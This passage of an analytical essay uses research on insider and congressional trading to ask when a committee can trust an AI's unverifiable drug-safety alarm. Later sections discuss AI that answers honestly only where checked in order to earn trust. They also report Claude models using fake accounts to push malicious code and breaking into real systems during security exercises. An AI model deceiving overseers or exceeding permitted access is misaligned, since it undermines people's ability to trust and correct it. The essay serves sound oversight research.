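Zhao's study measures how quickly the market now reacts to these filings. It covers 13,534 purchases from 2018 to 2024 in 1,192 companies worth $30 million to $500 million each, counting each line on a form as one purchase. Zhao sorted the purchases into five equal groups by how far the share price was below its high for the past year. In the group farthest below, where prices were down 77% on average, the abnormal return on the first trading day after the filing was 4.13%, compared with 0.86% in the group nearest the high. Similar shares far below their highs gained 0.14% on random days with no insider purchase.

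The shares in the first group were also about three times as volatile, so any news would have moved them more, and the gap does not by itself show that insiders who buy after a collapse know the most. After Zhao controlled for volatility and other differences, the gap shrank from 3.27 percentage points to 0.94, which fell short of the standard of evidence Zhao had set in advance. Relative to each share's usual volatility, the first-day reaction was still about 2.5 times as large in the farthest group, though other methods gave ratios from 1.3 to 3.5, and one showed no difference.

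The first-day gain is hard for an outsider to capture. Insiders reported 60% of these purchases after the market closed. In the group farthest below the high, the price after such a filing rose an average of 3.27% before the market opened the next morning and another 1.68% during the day. An outsider who read the form in the evening and bought at the opening price would have missed about two-thirds of the rise.

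A portfolio that bought after every filing and held each share for 30 trading days had an abnormal return of 2.10% a month. When Zhao skipped the first day, the return fell to 0.68%, which was not statistically significant. Followers may still have gained, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.1% to 1.4% and the estimate is nearly as large as the 0.82% that Cohen and colleagues reported as significant. The two portfolios differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but both results are close to the threshold for significance.

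For most followers, trading costs exceed the gains. Zhao considers 3% a realistic cost for buying and selling shares in companies this small. An outsider who waits an extra day after an evening filing earns an average abnormal return of 2.0% over 30 trading days, which becomes a loss of about 1% after costs. Large investors would do worse, because in more than half the cases a $50,000 order exceeds 5% of the shares' usual daily trading.

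The sample also leaves out many companies that later went bankrupt, were bought or changed their names, because Zhao downloaded the share prices in 2026, when such companies were often no longer in the database. This removed 34.7% of the purchases that had passed the earlier checks, including 47.7% of those from 2018 and 14.4% of those from 2024. Leaving out bankrupt companies makes following insiders look better than it was, while leaving out companies bought at a high price makes it look worse, so the net effect is unclear. Purchases made after a collapse, which had the largest reaction, could be the most affected, since those insiders may be betting on the company's survival.

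### When insiders know that others are watching

An insider who expects outsiders to read the filing may trade differently because of it. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, modelled an insider who trades several times and must disclose each trade afterwards. They extended a model by Albert Kyle (1985) that had no disclosure. In Kyle's model, the insider knows a share's true value, other investors trade at random, and dealers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders, so the insider can hide among the random orders.

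Suppose an insider trades in two rounds and must disclose the first trade before the second. If the first trade depended only on what the insider knew, disclosing it would reveal the share's true value, and the insider could not profit in the second round. But if dealers interpreted the first trade this way, an insider with good news could sell a few shares to mislead them and then buy many more at a price that was too low. So in equilibrium, the insider adds a random amount to the first trade, and the disclosure only partly reveals the share's value.

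Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. In Benabou and Laroque's model, insiders profit because the public can't tell their lies from honest mistakes. The dealers here know that the trade contains a random part and allow for it.

In the two-round version, under Kyle's usual assumptions, half of the variance of the disclosed trade is noise. The insider therefore trades in the wrong direction in a quarter of first rounds, selling a share worth more than its price or buying one worth less. This makes a disclosed purchase three times as likely if the share is underpriced as if it is overpriced, whereas without the noise a purchase would prove that the share was underpriced.

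Disclosure still helps outsiders in the model. After the first round, the market has resolved half of its uncertainty about the share's value, compared with about 31% without mandatory disclosure. Disclosure also lowers the insider's total expected profit by about a fifth.

Real insiders probably add less noise than this, because a misleading trade is useful only if the insider can reverse it, and the six-month rule takes away profits from quick reversals. They may have easier ways to hide, such as filing after the market closes, when fewer investors are paying attention. Biggerstaff and colleagues found that insiders were more likely to spread their trades over several months when they did this. Abnormal returns after a sequence of sales were also 58% larger if the insider had filed the first report after hours. Insiders also respond to legal risk. In Cohen and colleagues' data, the proportion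 of opportunistic traders fell after the SEC publicised cases of illegal insider trading.

### Sorting trades without knowing the reasons

Outsiders can partly distinguish informed trades from uninformed ones without knowing why an insider traded. Purchases are more useful than sales, and a purchase that breaks an insider's usual pattern is more useful than one that follows it. Like an AI's alarm, a trade is stronger evidence the less often it happens when there is nothing to report.

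Separating routine traders from other insiders requires a long record of past behaviour, which about two-thirds of insider trades did not have. Sorting also works best on people who don't know the rule. An insider who had read Cohen and colleagues' paper could sell some shares every November for three years, then sell on bad news in November of the fourth year and still look routine. The finding that routine traders' sales also predict losses is consistent with this, although most of those trades took place before the paper came out.

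More data about each trade may not help much. Zhao gave a machine-learning model 27 facts about each purchase, including the buyer's job, the size of the purchase and the recent share price. The model predicted whether the abnormal return would exceed 10% over 30 trading days. It ranked a random success above a random failure 67.6% of the time, but ranking the shares by volatility alone did almost as well, at 66.9%. Volatile shares are more likely to rise or fall by 10%, whether or not an insider has bought them.

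Neupane (2026), in *The Information Dynamics of Insider Intent*, found a similar result for sales. Insiders who plan to sell certain shares must file a notice, but they don't always go through with the sale. Several kinds of models, given public data, could not reliably predict which planned sales insiders would abandon.

In 2024, Zhao's model flagged 76.5% of the purchases that went on to gain more than 10% and about 53% of the others, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. It raised the chance of such a gain from 26% to 34%. An investor who spreads money over hundreds of trades may profit from that small an advantage if costs are low enough. The drug committee has only one alarm to judge, and a ratio of 1.4 would raise its estimate from 20% to 26%.

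## What did outsiders gain by following trades by members of Congress?

Members of the US Congress may trade shares, even in companies that their own legislation affects. They often hear about investigations, contracts and new rules before the public does, so many investors expect to profit by copying them. Two funds, NANC and KRUZ, track members' disclosed trades (Roodman, Sy and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning*). Other investors copy the trades of Paul Pelosi, husband of the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi (Ma, 2025, *Leaders in Congress outperform rank-and-file lawmakers on stock trades*).

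### The disclosure rules

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 confirmed that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress and made them disclose their trades sooner. They must report any trade in shares or bonds worth more than $1,000, including trades by a spouse or dependent child. The deadline is 30 days after the member learns of the trade or 45 days after the trade, whichever comes first, while corporate insiders have two business days to report theirs.

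The real delay can be longer. In an example from the House Ethics Committee's *2026 Instruction Guide* (2026), a member's spouse buys shares on July 9 and doesn't tell the member until September 3. The report is due on August 23, but the member owes no late fee if it arrives before September 22, about 75 days after the purchase.

Members' trade reports give only a range for the value of each trade, so a purchase of $1,001 looks the same as one of $15,000. Members don't have to file these reports for trades in mutual funds or exchange-traded funds. They can also file on paper, and the public then gets a scan.

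### Large gains for senators in the 1990s

Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues (2004), in *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate*, studied about 5,700 trades that senators and their families made between 1993 and 1998. They modelled a fund that bought whatever senators bought, put more money into the larger purchases, and held each share for a year. After adjustment for risk, the fund beat the market by 0.85% a month, or about 10% a year. Jeng and colleagues had found an advantage of a little over 6% a year for corporate insiders. The shares that senators sold lagged the market by 0.12% a month.

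An investor who read this in 2004 had good reason to think that senators knew something the market didn't. People copying the senators' trades can't explain the gains, because senators at the time reported their trades only once a year and the public learned of them five to 17 months later.

The delay also left little gain for a follower. If senators traded evenly throughout the year, someone who bought each share on its disclosure date would have held it for an average of only about two of the 12 months over which the researchers measured the gain. At 0.85% a month, that is worth less than 2% before trading costs.

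Senators with less than seven years' service did significantly better than those with more than 16, which doesn't fit the idea that power brings information.

### A second look at the same results

In *Capitol Losses* (2013), Eggers and Hainmueller accepted Ziobrowski and colleagues' figures but disputed what those figures showed. Newspapers had quoted a gap of about 12% a year between the returns on shares senators bought and those they sold. That was the largest of eight estimates, at most three of which were statistically significant. It gave the most weight to the biggest investors, and four senators had made nearly half of the trades. Other ways of weighting senators and trades gave gaps about half as large, which could have been due to chance.

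Ziobrowski and colleagues had also reported that shares bought by members of the House of Representatives between 1985 and 2001 beat the market by 6% a year. Eggers and Hainmueller pointed out that the shares members sold did just as well afterwards. If members had been trading on inside information, the shares they bought should have done better than the ones they sold.

In a sample of 48,309 trades from 2004 to 2008, the shares that members of Congress bought beat those they sold by 1.2% a year when larger trades counted for more, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.7% to 3.0%. That rules out an advantage anywhere near 12% a year for Congress as a whole. The evidence about the average House member is weaker because the interval is wider, running from about −0.8% to 7.7% around an estimate of 3.4%.

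Eggers and Hainmueller reconstructed members' actual portfolios from year-end holdings and found that they trailed an index fund by 2% to 3% a year. From January 2004 to the end of 2008, $100 would have shrunk to about $69 in the average member's portfolio and $80 in the index. After this finding, the investor who had been impressed in 2004 should have expected little from a typical member's trade.

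But a few members may still have had useful private information. In *Trading on Private Information*, Karadas (2019) found that over nearly the same period, 2004 to 2010, the trades of powerful Republicans earned abnormal returns of more than 35% a year if each position was held for one week. The group is narrow and the holding period very short, so this could be the kind of chance result that turns up when researchers compare many groups. Even if the gains were real, outsiders couldn't have shared in them, because members disclosed their trades months later. Karadas found that the gains disappeared after the STOCK Act passed.

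### Ordinary investors after 2012

The STOCK Act let people who followed congressional trades learn about them sooner, but there were fewer trades to follow. According to the Cato Institute, senators reported 7,582 transactions in 2010 and 2,475 in 2015.

*Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) examined the trades of all members of Congress and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023. On average, members' portfolios at best matched the market. Their holdings tracked the recommendations of financial professionals, and the timing of their trades largely followed the mood of ordinary investors, which the researchers estimated from social media posts.

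This helps explain the poor returns. When a member buys a share because analysts recommend it and social media is enthusiastic, the purchase gives the public no new information. An investor who has read the same analysts and treats the member's purchase as further good news is counting the same evidence twice.

### Congressional leaders

Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, reached a very different result for a small group. They studied trades from 1995 to 2021 by people who became Speaker, floor leader, whip, or chair of a party caucus or conference. Of the 47 people who held such posts in that period, only 20 traded shares both before and after taking one. Wei and Zhou matched each leader with an ordinary member of similar age and length of service, also taking party, chamber and gender into account.

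Before the leaders took office, both groups did about equally badly. Afterwards, the leaders' trades outperformed their peers' by 47 percentage points a year. If the leaders were simply better investors, the gap should have been there from the start. A recovery from bad luck isn't a convincing explanation either, because the peers' results had been about as poor and hardly improved.

The 47 points measure how the shares did in the year after a trade, not how fast leaders' wealth grew. The sample is also tiny, so a few very successful investments could account for much of the gap, and the next leader might not repeat them. That element of luck remains even though, as the researchers reply in Dinerstein's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*, the sample covers every leader there was to study. Eggers and Hainmueller had found that members in leadership positions trailed the market between 2004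 and 2008, as other members did, although they included committee leaders and measured whole portfolios instead of trades.

Wei and Zhou propose two ways that leaders gain. The first is political influence. Leaders help decide which bills come to a vote, and their returns were higher when their party controlled the chamber. *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, Wei and Zhou's own summary, adds that companies whose shares leaders sold were more likely to face investigations or hearings in the following months. Companies whose shares leaders bought received more federal contracts over the next one to two years, including more awarded without competition. Leaders may therefore have helped cause the price rises as well as foreseen them.

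The other channel is access to companies. Leaders did especially well with shares in companies that had donated to their campaigns or had headquarters in their home states. Their trades also predicted news that executives would know in advance, such as a higher dividend, but not outside shocks such as lawsuits. This pattern suggests executives tipped them off. Dinerstein mentions a more innocent possibility, that leaders could have worked out much of this from knowing which laws were coming.

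Wei and Zhou also tested portfolios that copied leaders' trades from either the trade date or the disclosure date. Dinerstein writes that both beat expectations, but gives no figures. For most of the period tested, leaders reported their trades once a year; they have had to report within 45 days only since 2012. An average over the whole period is therefore a poor guide to what someone copying leaders today would earn.

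### What copying earned after disclosure

*Trading on the Hill*, which appears to be a student thesis from the University of Gothenburg, tests copying directly. It measures returns from the disclosure date for 5,225 purchases that House members reported between January 2020 and December 2024. The shares did significantly worse than expected over the next 20 and 40 days. A fund that copied every purchase equally had an abnormal return of about −0.4% a month after trading costs, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

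A student thesis deserves less weight than published research, but this one measures exactly what a follower would want to know, and its result fits with Chen and Sacerdote's. The losses came mainly from purchases by Democrats, while the result for purchases by Republicans was near zero. That difference may only reflect which industries did well in those five years. The thesis also doesn't contradict Wei and Zhou, since few House members are leaders.

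Followers may have done worse than the market because their combined buying pushed up the prices they paid. A 2023 study by Abdurakhmonov and colleagues found that share prices rise when members disclose purchases. If the price later falls back, anyone who bought just after the rise loses money, even if the member's choice was no worse than average.

Roodman and colleagues trained a model on records of lobbying, campaign donations and committee posts to predict which trades by members of Congress would beat the S&P 500. They dated each trade by its filing, so the model used only information that an outsider would have had. In preliminary tests it predicted better than simpler models over long periods, but that doesn't show that a follower would have made money after costs.

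### Members who time or obscure their filings

Followers see only what members disclose, and members have some control over when and how they disclose it. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, a preliminary paper by Hutton, Shu and Song (2025), examined trades disclosed between 2013 and 2023. The trades members disclosed in the run-up to elections were less profitable than those they disclosed at other times. Members were also more likely to miss the legal deadline in election years, especially for profitable trades and in close races. Retiring members, who were not facing another election, showed no such pattern of disclosing profitable trades late. The usual penalty for late disclosure is $200, and officials often waive it.

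Someone who copied every disclosed trade would therefore have copied the weaker ones promptly before an election and some of the better ones late. A late filing may indicate a profitable trade, but much of the profit may be gone by then.

Paper forms have a similar effect. In *Unreadable Political Trades*, also a preliminary paper, Dong, Xu and Yu (2026) sorted 5,113 House filings from 2014 to 2022 into typed electronic documents and scans that computers can't easily read. The scans made up less than a third of the filings but contained about two-thirds of the trades. Purchases in the scans earned 0.33 to 0.41 percentage points more over the 22 to 40 trading days after the trade. Trades in the scans were also more likely to belong to a spouse or child, and slightly more likely to be reported right at the 30-day deadline.

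This is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem. The researchers list controls for the share, the month and economic news, but not for who was trading. Members who prefer paper may be better investors or have better advisers. A follower could hardly have used the difference anyway, because most of it had appeared within 22 trading days (about a month), before most of these forms became public.

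### Which trades should an investor compare?

To judge a new trade, an investor needs a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to show how this one is likely to turn out. "Trades by people with access to secret information" is too broad, because it includes every member of Congress, and having access doesn't show that a particular trade uses the information. Members also buy shares because analysts recommend them, or to show support for companies in their home state.

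Hutton and colleagues describe the case of Representative Mike Garcia, who sold Boeing shares weeks before his committee released a highly critical report about the company's part in fatal crashes. Garcia disclosed the sale well after the deadline, just after winning re-election by 333 votes. The timing should raise the probability that he used information from the committee. But many members sell shares in large companies every year, and some of those sales will come shortly before bad news by chance. How much the probability should rise depends on how often that happens, which a single case can't show.

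An average across all members of Congress can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 members each make the same number of purchases. Four are well-informed leaders whose shares beat the market by 20% a year, and the other 96 choose shares that trail it by 1%. The average is −0.16%, so a study of all 100 would find no advantage, and someone who copied them all would roughly match the market. Someone who copied only the four would beat it by 20% a year. Chen and Sacerdote's result and Wei and Zhou's can therefore both be true.

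An investor who searches for informed members of Congress can also find groups that only seem informed. If 20 groups of members all trade at random, about one will look significantly better or worse than the market at the usual 5% standard. Leaders, whom an outsider can identify from public records, are a more believable group than most because there was a reason, before anyone looked at their returns, to expect them to know more. It is much harder to think of a reason in advance why powerful Republicans with little trading experience should do best over one week.

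On current evidence, an ordinary member's disclosed purchase has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as a sign that the share will beat the market. A leader's purchase probably has a higher ratio, but nobody can say how much higher because the evidence covers 20 leaders and mixed disclosure rules.

### How far the comparison extends to an AI adviser

None of these studies involved AI, so any lesson for the drug committee is an inference from a different setting. Some differences make an AI's alarm weaker evidence than a trade, and others make it stronger.

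People who buy shares lose money if the price falls, so hardly anyone buys a share they expect to do badly, except to mislead the market, as in Huddart and colleagues' model. A purchase is therefore fairly good evidence that the buyer is sincere. But the congressional studies show that outsiders can still learn little from a sincere purchase, since most members seem to have risked their own money on what everyone else already believed. The committee can't assume even sincerity from an AI that risks nothing, but the AI may be far more competent at analysing patient records than the average member of Congress is at choosing shares.

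Followers of corporate insiders and followers of Congress did badly for different reasons. Early price moves and trading costs used up most of the value of what corporate insiders knew, whereas ordinary members of Congress seem to have known little. An AI that knows little would be equally useless to the committee. But the drug case has no equivalent of a moving share price, because a harmful drug stays harmful however many people have heard the warning. The committee can still protect patients by acting a week later.

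Insiders' own returns are therefore a better guide than their followers' returns to how much the trades revealed. Followers' poor returns don't show that advice from a better-informed source isn't worth taking. The exception is advice whose value depends on acting before others do. If an AI advises several bidders to buy the same company, the price will rise until little of the gain remains.

People could also correct mistakes, because anyone could look up what a share did after a senator bought it. That is how Eggers and Hainmueller could test the belief that members of Congress beat the market. But learning was slow. If members' purchases beat the market by 2% a year, and the results of individual trades varied with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, it would take about 1,500 independent trades to have even a 50% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual significance level.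 Real trades overlap in time and often involve the same companies, so the number would be higher.

If the drug committee starts out trusting the AI too much, as the investor of 2004 trusted senators too much, there may be no later study to correct that mistake.

The problem of choosing a reference class applies most directly here. The committee knows that the AI has access to millions of patient records, but not whether it based this alarm on them. Like a member of Congress who buys stocks that are popular on social media, the AI may be repeating published concerns that the committee has already taken into account.

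Suppose the AI properly analyses the records for 10% of drugs, and flags 50% of the harmful ones and 1% of the safe ones. For the other 90%, it repeats published worries and flags 20% of drugs, harmful or not. If the committee can't tell where a flag came from, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and a committee that thought the drug had a 20% chance of being harmful should move to 24%. If it knew the flag came from a proper analysis, the ratio would be 50 and it should move to 93%, well above the 80% it needs to withdraw the drug.

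The committee might be able to find out by asking the AI about the same drug without giving it the records. If the AI raises the same alarm with the same confidence, the records may have had little effect on its answer.

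## Does a record on checkable questions justify trust on uncheckable ones?

The drug committee can't verify this alarm, but it may be able to verify many of the AI's other recommendations. Suppose it finds 300 earlier ones whose outcomes are now known, and the AI was right every time.

### What 300 correct answers show

If the AI's true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 independent cases right, and a higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely. The committee can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. After n checks without an error, this limit is roughly 3/n, or about 10% for 30 checks and 0.1% for 3,000.

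Suppose all 300 drugs proved safe and the AI had cleared every one. The limit then applies to its false alarm rate. If the AI also flags every harmful drug, its alarms have a likelihood ratio of at least about 100. At a ratio of 100, an alarm would move the committee that started at 20% to 96%, but would move the one that started at 1% only to 50%.

The limit is cautious, and the committee could use an average instead. If it considered every false alarm rate equally likely before it checked, it should now expect a false alarm on about 1 in 302 safe drugs. The committee that started at 1% would then move to 75%, still short of the 80% it needs to withdraw the drug.

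These figures also assume that the committee's checks catch every error. If the checks catch only a random half of errors, the limit doubles to 2%. If they always miss one kind of error, for example because they use the same misleading patient records as the AI, the record puts no limit on errors of that kind.

Most importantly, the calculation treats the new recommendation as a random draw from the same pool as the 300, and it might not be one for several reasons.

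### Harder questions

Checkable questions tend to be easier to answer. If a drug causes a rash within a day, doctors can see it, and an AI can easily find it in the records. If a drug causes a slow harm that looks like the illness it treats, the AI is more likely to miss it, and its answer is hard to check for much the same reason. Training may widen the gap in performance between checkable and uncheckable questions, as it seems to have done between mathematics and work that is harder to score.

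With enough checked cases, the committee could look for a trend in the error rate as questions take longer to check. Suppose the AI made 2 errors in 1,000 questions that took an hour to check, 10 in 1,000 that took a day and 50 in 1,000 that took a month. The error rate rises fivefold at each step, so about 25% would be a reasonable guess for questions that would take years. If the AI raised false alarms about 25% of safe drugs, the likelihood ratio of an alarm couldn't exceed 4, and the committee that started at 20% would move to 50% at most. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, but the overall error rate of 2% would be a worse guide. The record of 300 correct answers can't show such a trend because it contains no errors.

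### Choosing what to report

An adviser may also choose which recommendations to make. If the AI made its 300 recommendations only because the evidence in those cases was unusually clear, its record is a poor guide to its reliability on a drug the committee selected. The record is a better guide if the AI raised the current concern without being asked and by the same standard.

Picking the most striking result from many creates another problem, which Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. This is because the highest estimate is usually one that happened to be too high.

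In the simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1, meaning that it typically misses by about that much. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The average rises to about 2 with 30 options and about 2.5 with 100.

Suppose the AI estimates how many deaths each of 100 drugs causes per 10,000 patients. Every drug actually causes 10, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5, so an AI that reports only that drug will overstate its harm by about 2.5 deaths, even if it is honest.

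The problem is smaller when the options really differ, because the one that looks best is then more likely to be best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in the original figures, but this pattern remained.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls it towards what one would have expected without it. If the true values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and the estimates have a standard error of σ, then

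adjusted estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When all the drugs cause 10 deaths, τ is 0 and every adjusted estimate is 10, which is correct. If the true figures instead vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 100 estimates will average about 13.5, and the drug it belongs to will cause about 11.8 deaths on average. The formula halves the estimate's distance from 10, which also gives about 11.8.

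*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the adjustment removes the bias only if the prior is right. A committee that believed the drugs' true figures had a standard deviation of 2 would adjust 13.5 only to 12.8, about one death too high. If it believed the standard deviation was 0.5, it would adjust to 10.7, about one death too low.

Adjusting estimates toward the average can also change which drug looks worst. Suppose one drug's estimate is 13, from a small study with a standard error of 2, and another's is 12, from a large study with a standard error of 0.5. If the true figures average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the first estimate falls to 10.6 and the second to 11.6, so the second drug now looks worse. An AI that ranked drugs by raw estimates would tend to rank the least studied ones as worst.

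For a yes-or-no claim, Bayes' rule makes the same kind of correction. A committee that starts at 1% and multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio has already allowed for most drugs in the screen being safe, so it doesn't need to discount the claim again for the 99 other drugs the AI looked at.

An alarming result is weaker evidence if the AI analysed this drug in many ways and reported only the most alarming result. Suppose each analysis always detects real harm and has a 1% chance of wrongly suggesting harm. An alarming result from a single analysis then has a likelihood ratio of 100, which would raise the committee's probability of harm from 20% to 96%. If the AI ran 20 analyses with independent errors, there was an 18% chance that at least one would make a safe drug look harmful. The ratio falls to 5.5, and the committee's probability rises only to 58%. The committee should therefore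 find out how many analyses the AI ran, if possible from the computer's logs rather than from the AI.

### Good behaviour where someone can check

A dishonest AI that tells the truth to build a reputation will also have a clean record. The committee can't detect such an AI by checking more cases of the same kind.

Suppose the committee gives a probability of 60% to the AI being right about everything, 20% to it being right only where someone can check, and 20% to it guessing and being right half the time. After ten correct answers, guessing is very unlikely, and the other two possibilities have probabilities of about 75% and 25%. The next 290 correct answers barely change those figures, because the AI would be certain to give them under either possibility.

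If an AI that is right only where someone can check would raise the alarm about half of the drugs no one can check, harmful or not, the likelihood ratio of this alarm is 7. The committee that started with a 20% probability of harm moves to 64% and keeps the drug. The ratio would still be 7 after 3,000 correct answers to checkable questions, because such an AI would get those right too.

Writing on universality in AI alignment addresses this problem. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows everything that the system it oversees knows. A standard example is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often reached theorems by intuition without proving them. Someone who checked many of these theorems and found them true could trust his intuition for similar theorems on that record alone. But if the same intuition also supports claims that nobody can test, the overseer needs a further reason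 to think it works for those claims too.

A prior can supply that reason, though the record alone can't. It may be more plausible from the start that a process produces true statements in general than that it does so only where we can check them. This is clearly the case for Ramanujan, since it would be odd if his intuition failed on exactly the theorems that other mathematicians couldn't yet prove. An AI that makes only honest mistakes is a similar case, except that it may make more of them on harder questions.

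The argument from a good record fails if the AI has goals of its own and gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. Such an AI would have good reason to answer falsely exactly where nobody can check. It differs from an honest AI in why it gives its answers, which the answers don't show. To justify trust on uncheckable questions, the overseer would have to learn what is going on inside the AI, or at least find evidence about its motives.

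### The records of current AI systems

Evidence on whether models' confidence matches their accuracy comes almost entirely from questions with known answers. ConfidenceBench found some models overconfident and others underconfident, and ChatGPT solved far fewer open problems than it predicted. These tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show that calibration always gets worse as questions get harder. But they give the committee no reason to assume that a model well calibrated on an examination will also be well calibrated on a new analysis of patient records.

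Forecasting contests are a better test in some ways. The organisers choose the questions, so a model can't pick the easy ones, and nobody knows the answers yet. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The best humans still have some advantage, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

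*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) describes a similar result on another test, ForecastBench, where AI agents have become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. De Neufville, a forecaster, argued a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thinks the models are close to competing with them.

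These results are good evidence that AI can weigh incomplete information about as well as skilled people can. That is relevant to the drug committee, whose question also requires judgment. But the committee's question may never get an agreed answer, as every contest question eventually must. The contests are also weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest AI that knew it would be scored would still have good reason to forecast as well as it could.

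These results do show that a record helps an overseer choose between advisers. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, so an overseer who weighted every available AI equally would have done much worse than one who relied on the best ten.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the figure counts only mistakes found within a day, so it isn't an estimate of the model's error rate.

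It also leaves out the problems on which the model made no progress. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Someone who judged the model by the manuscripts alone would expect far too much from it on a new problem. OpenAI could leave out many failures because one can often tell from a proof whether an attempt has succeeded. The committee's AI has no comparable way to discard a bad analysis.

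About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026). The other 55% may be less sound, even though the same model wrote them. Some may lack such a proof because the argument was harder to put into that form, or because an attempt to do so exposed a gap. The checked papers are strong evidence that the model can do mathematics at this level, but weaker evidence that any particular unchecked paper is correct. They are weaker still as evidence for the AI's conclusions about drugs, which depend on which patients it compared as well as on whether its reasoning was valid.

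### The evidence on honesty

Researchers have much less evidence about whether a model behaves well when nobody can check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as their developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or only taught them to do well on the tests.

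When the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Either would produce good test results, but only better training would give an overseer a reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere.

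Even a record of misconduct depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises, after being told they were in a simulation. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed, in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

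In that wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. This was probably the only practical way to read so many, but it means the clean result depends partly on trusting one Claude model's judgment of others, so it isn't full verification.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend, is unlikely. Among many kinds of evidence, it uses a track record, treating experience with earlier Claude models as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

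Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

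That is reassuring about catastrophes but is little help to the drug committee. The committee consults an AI because it is very capable, so it can't rely on an argument that the AI's abilities are limited, and that argument gets weaker with each new model. Raising a false alarm about a drug also takes far less ability than causing a catastrophe, so an AI that couldn't seize control of anything could still bias an estimate upwards.

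Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. If specialists who have read a company's internal risk report remain this unsure about its models, a committee with only the AI's answers and a list of past successes should be at least as unsure.

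### Learning reliability from verified answers

An overseer that receives verified answers can estimate each adviser's reliability separately for different kinds of question, which is more precise than counting successes. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) introduces a way to do this for a language model that consults other models and later learns which were right.

1. The consulting model turns the question and each adviser's answer into lists of numbers that represent their content.
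2. The method predicts a score for each answer. Part of the score reflects how well that adviser has done on similar questions, and part reflects the answer itself.
3. It converts the score into a probability that the answer is correct. With no verified cases, every adviser starts at 50%.
4. When the correct answer becomes known, the method updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. The update is larger for kinds of question it has seldom seen.

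Converting the score into a probability allows for uncertainty about the adviser. The probability is Φ(μ/√(1 + v)), where μ is the predicted score, v is the uncertainty about it and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.8 gives 79% when v is 0 but only 66% when v is 3. An adviser with an excellent record in one field therefore gets a more cautious rating when a question looks unfamiliar.

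The consulting model pays less attention to advisers with lower ratings. It also decides whether to take advice at all. Let κ be its chance of being right alone, ρ its chance of being right with trustworthy advice and δ the accuracy it loses by listening to bad advice. It consults only if its trust in the best adviser is at least

δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

as long as δ is positive and ρ is greater than κ. If it is right 70% of the time alone and 90% with good advice, and loses 20 points with bad advice, it needs trust of at least 50%. If it is right 80% of the time alone, the threshold rises to 67%.

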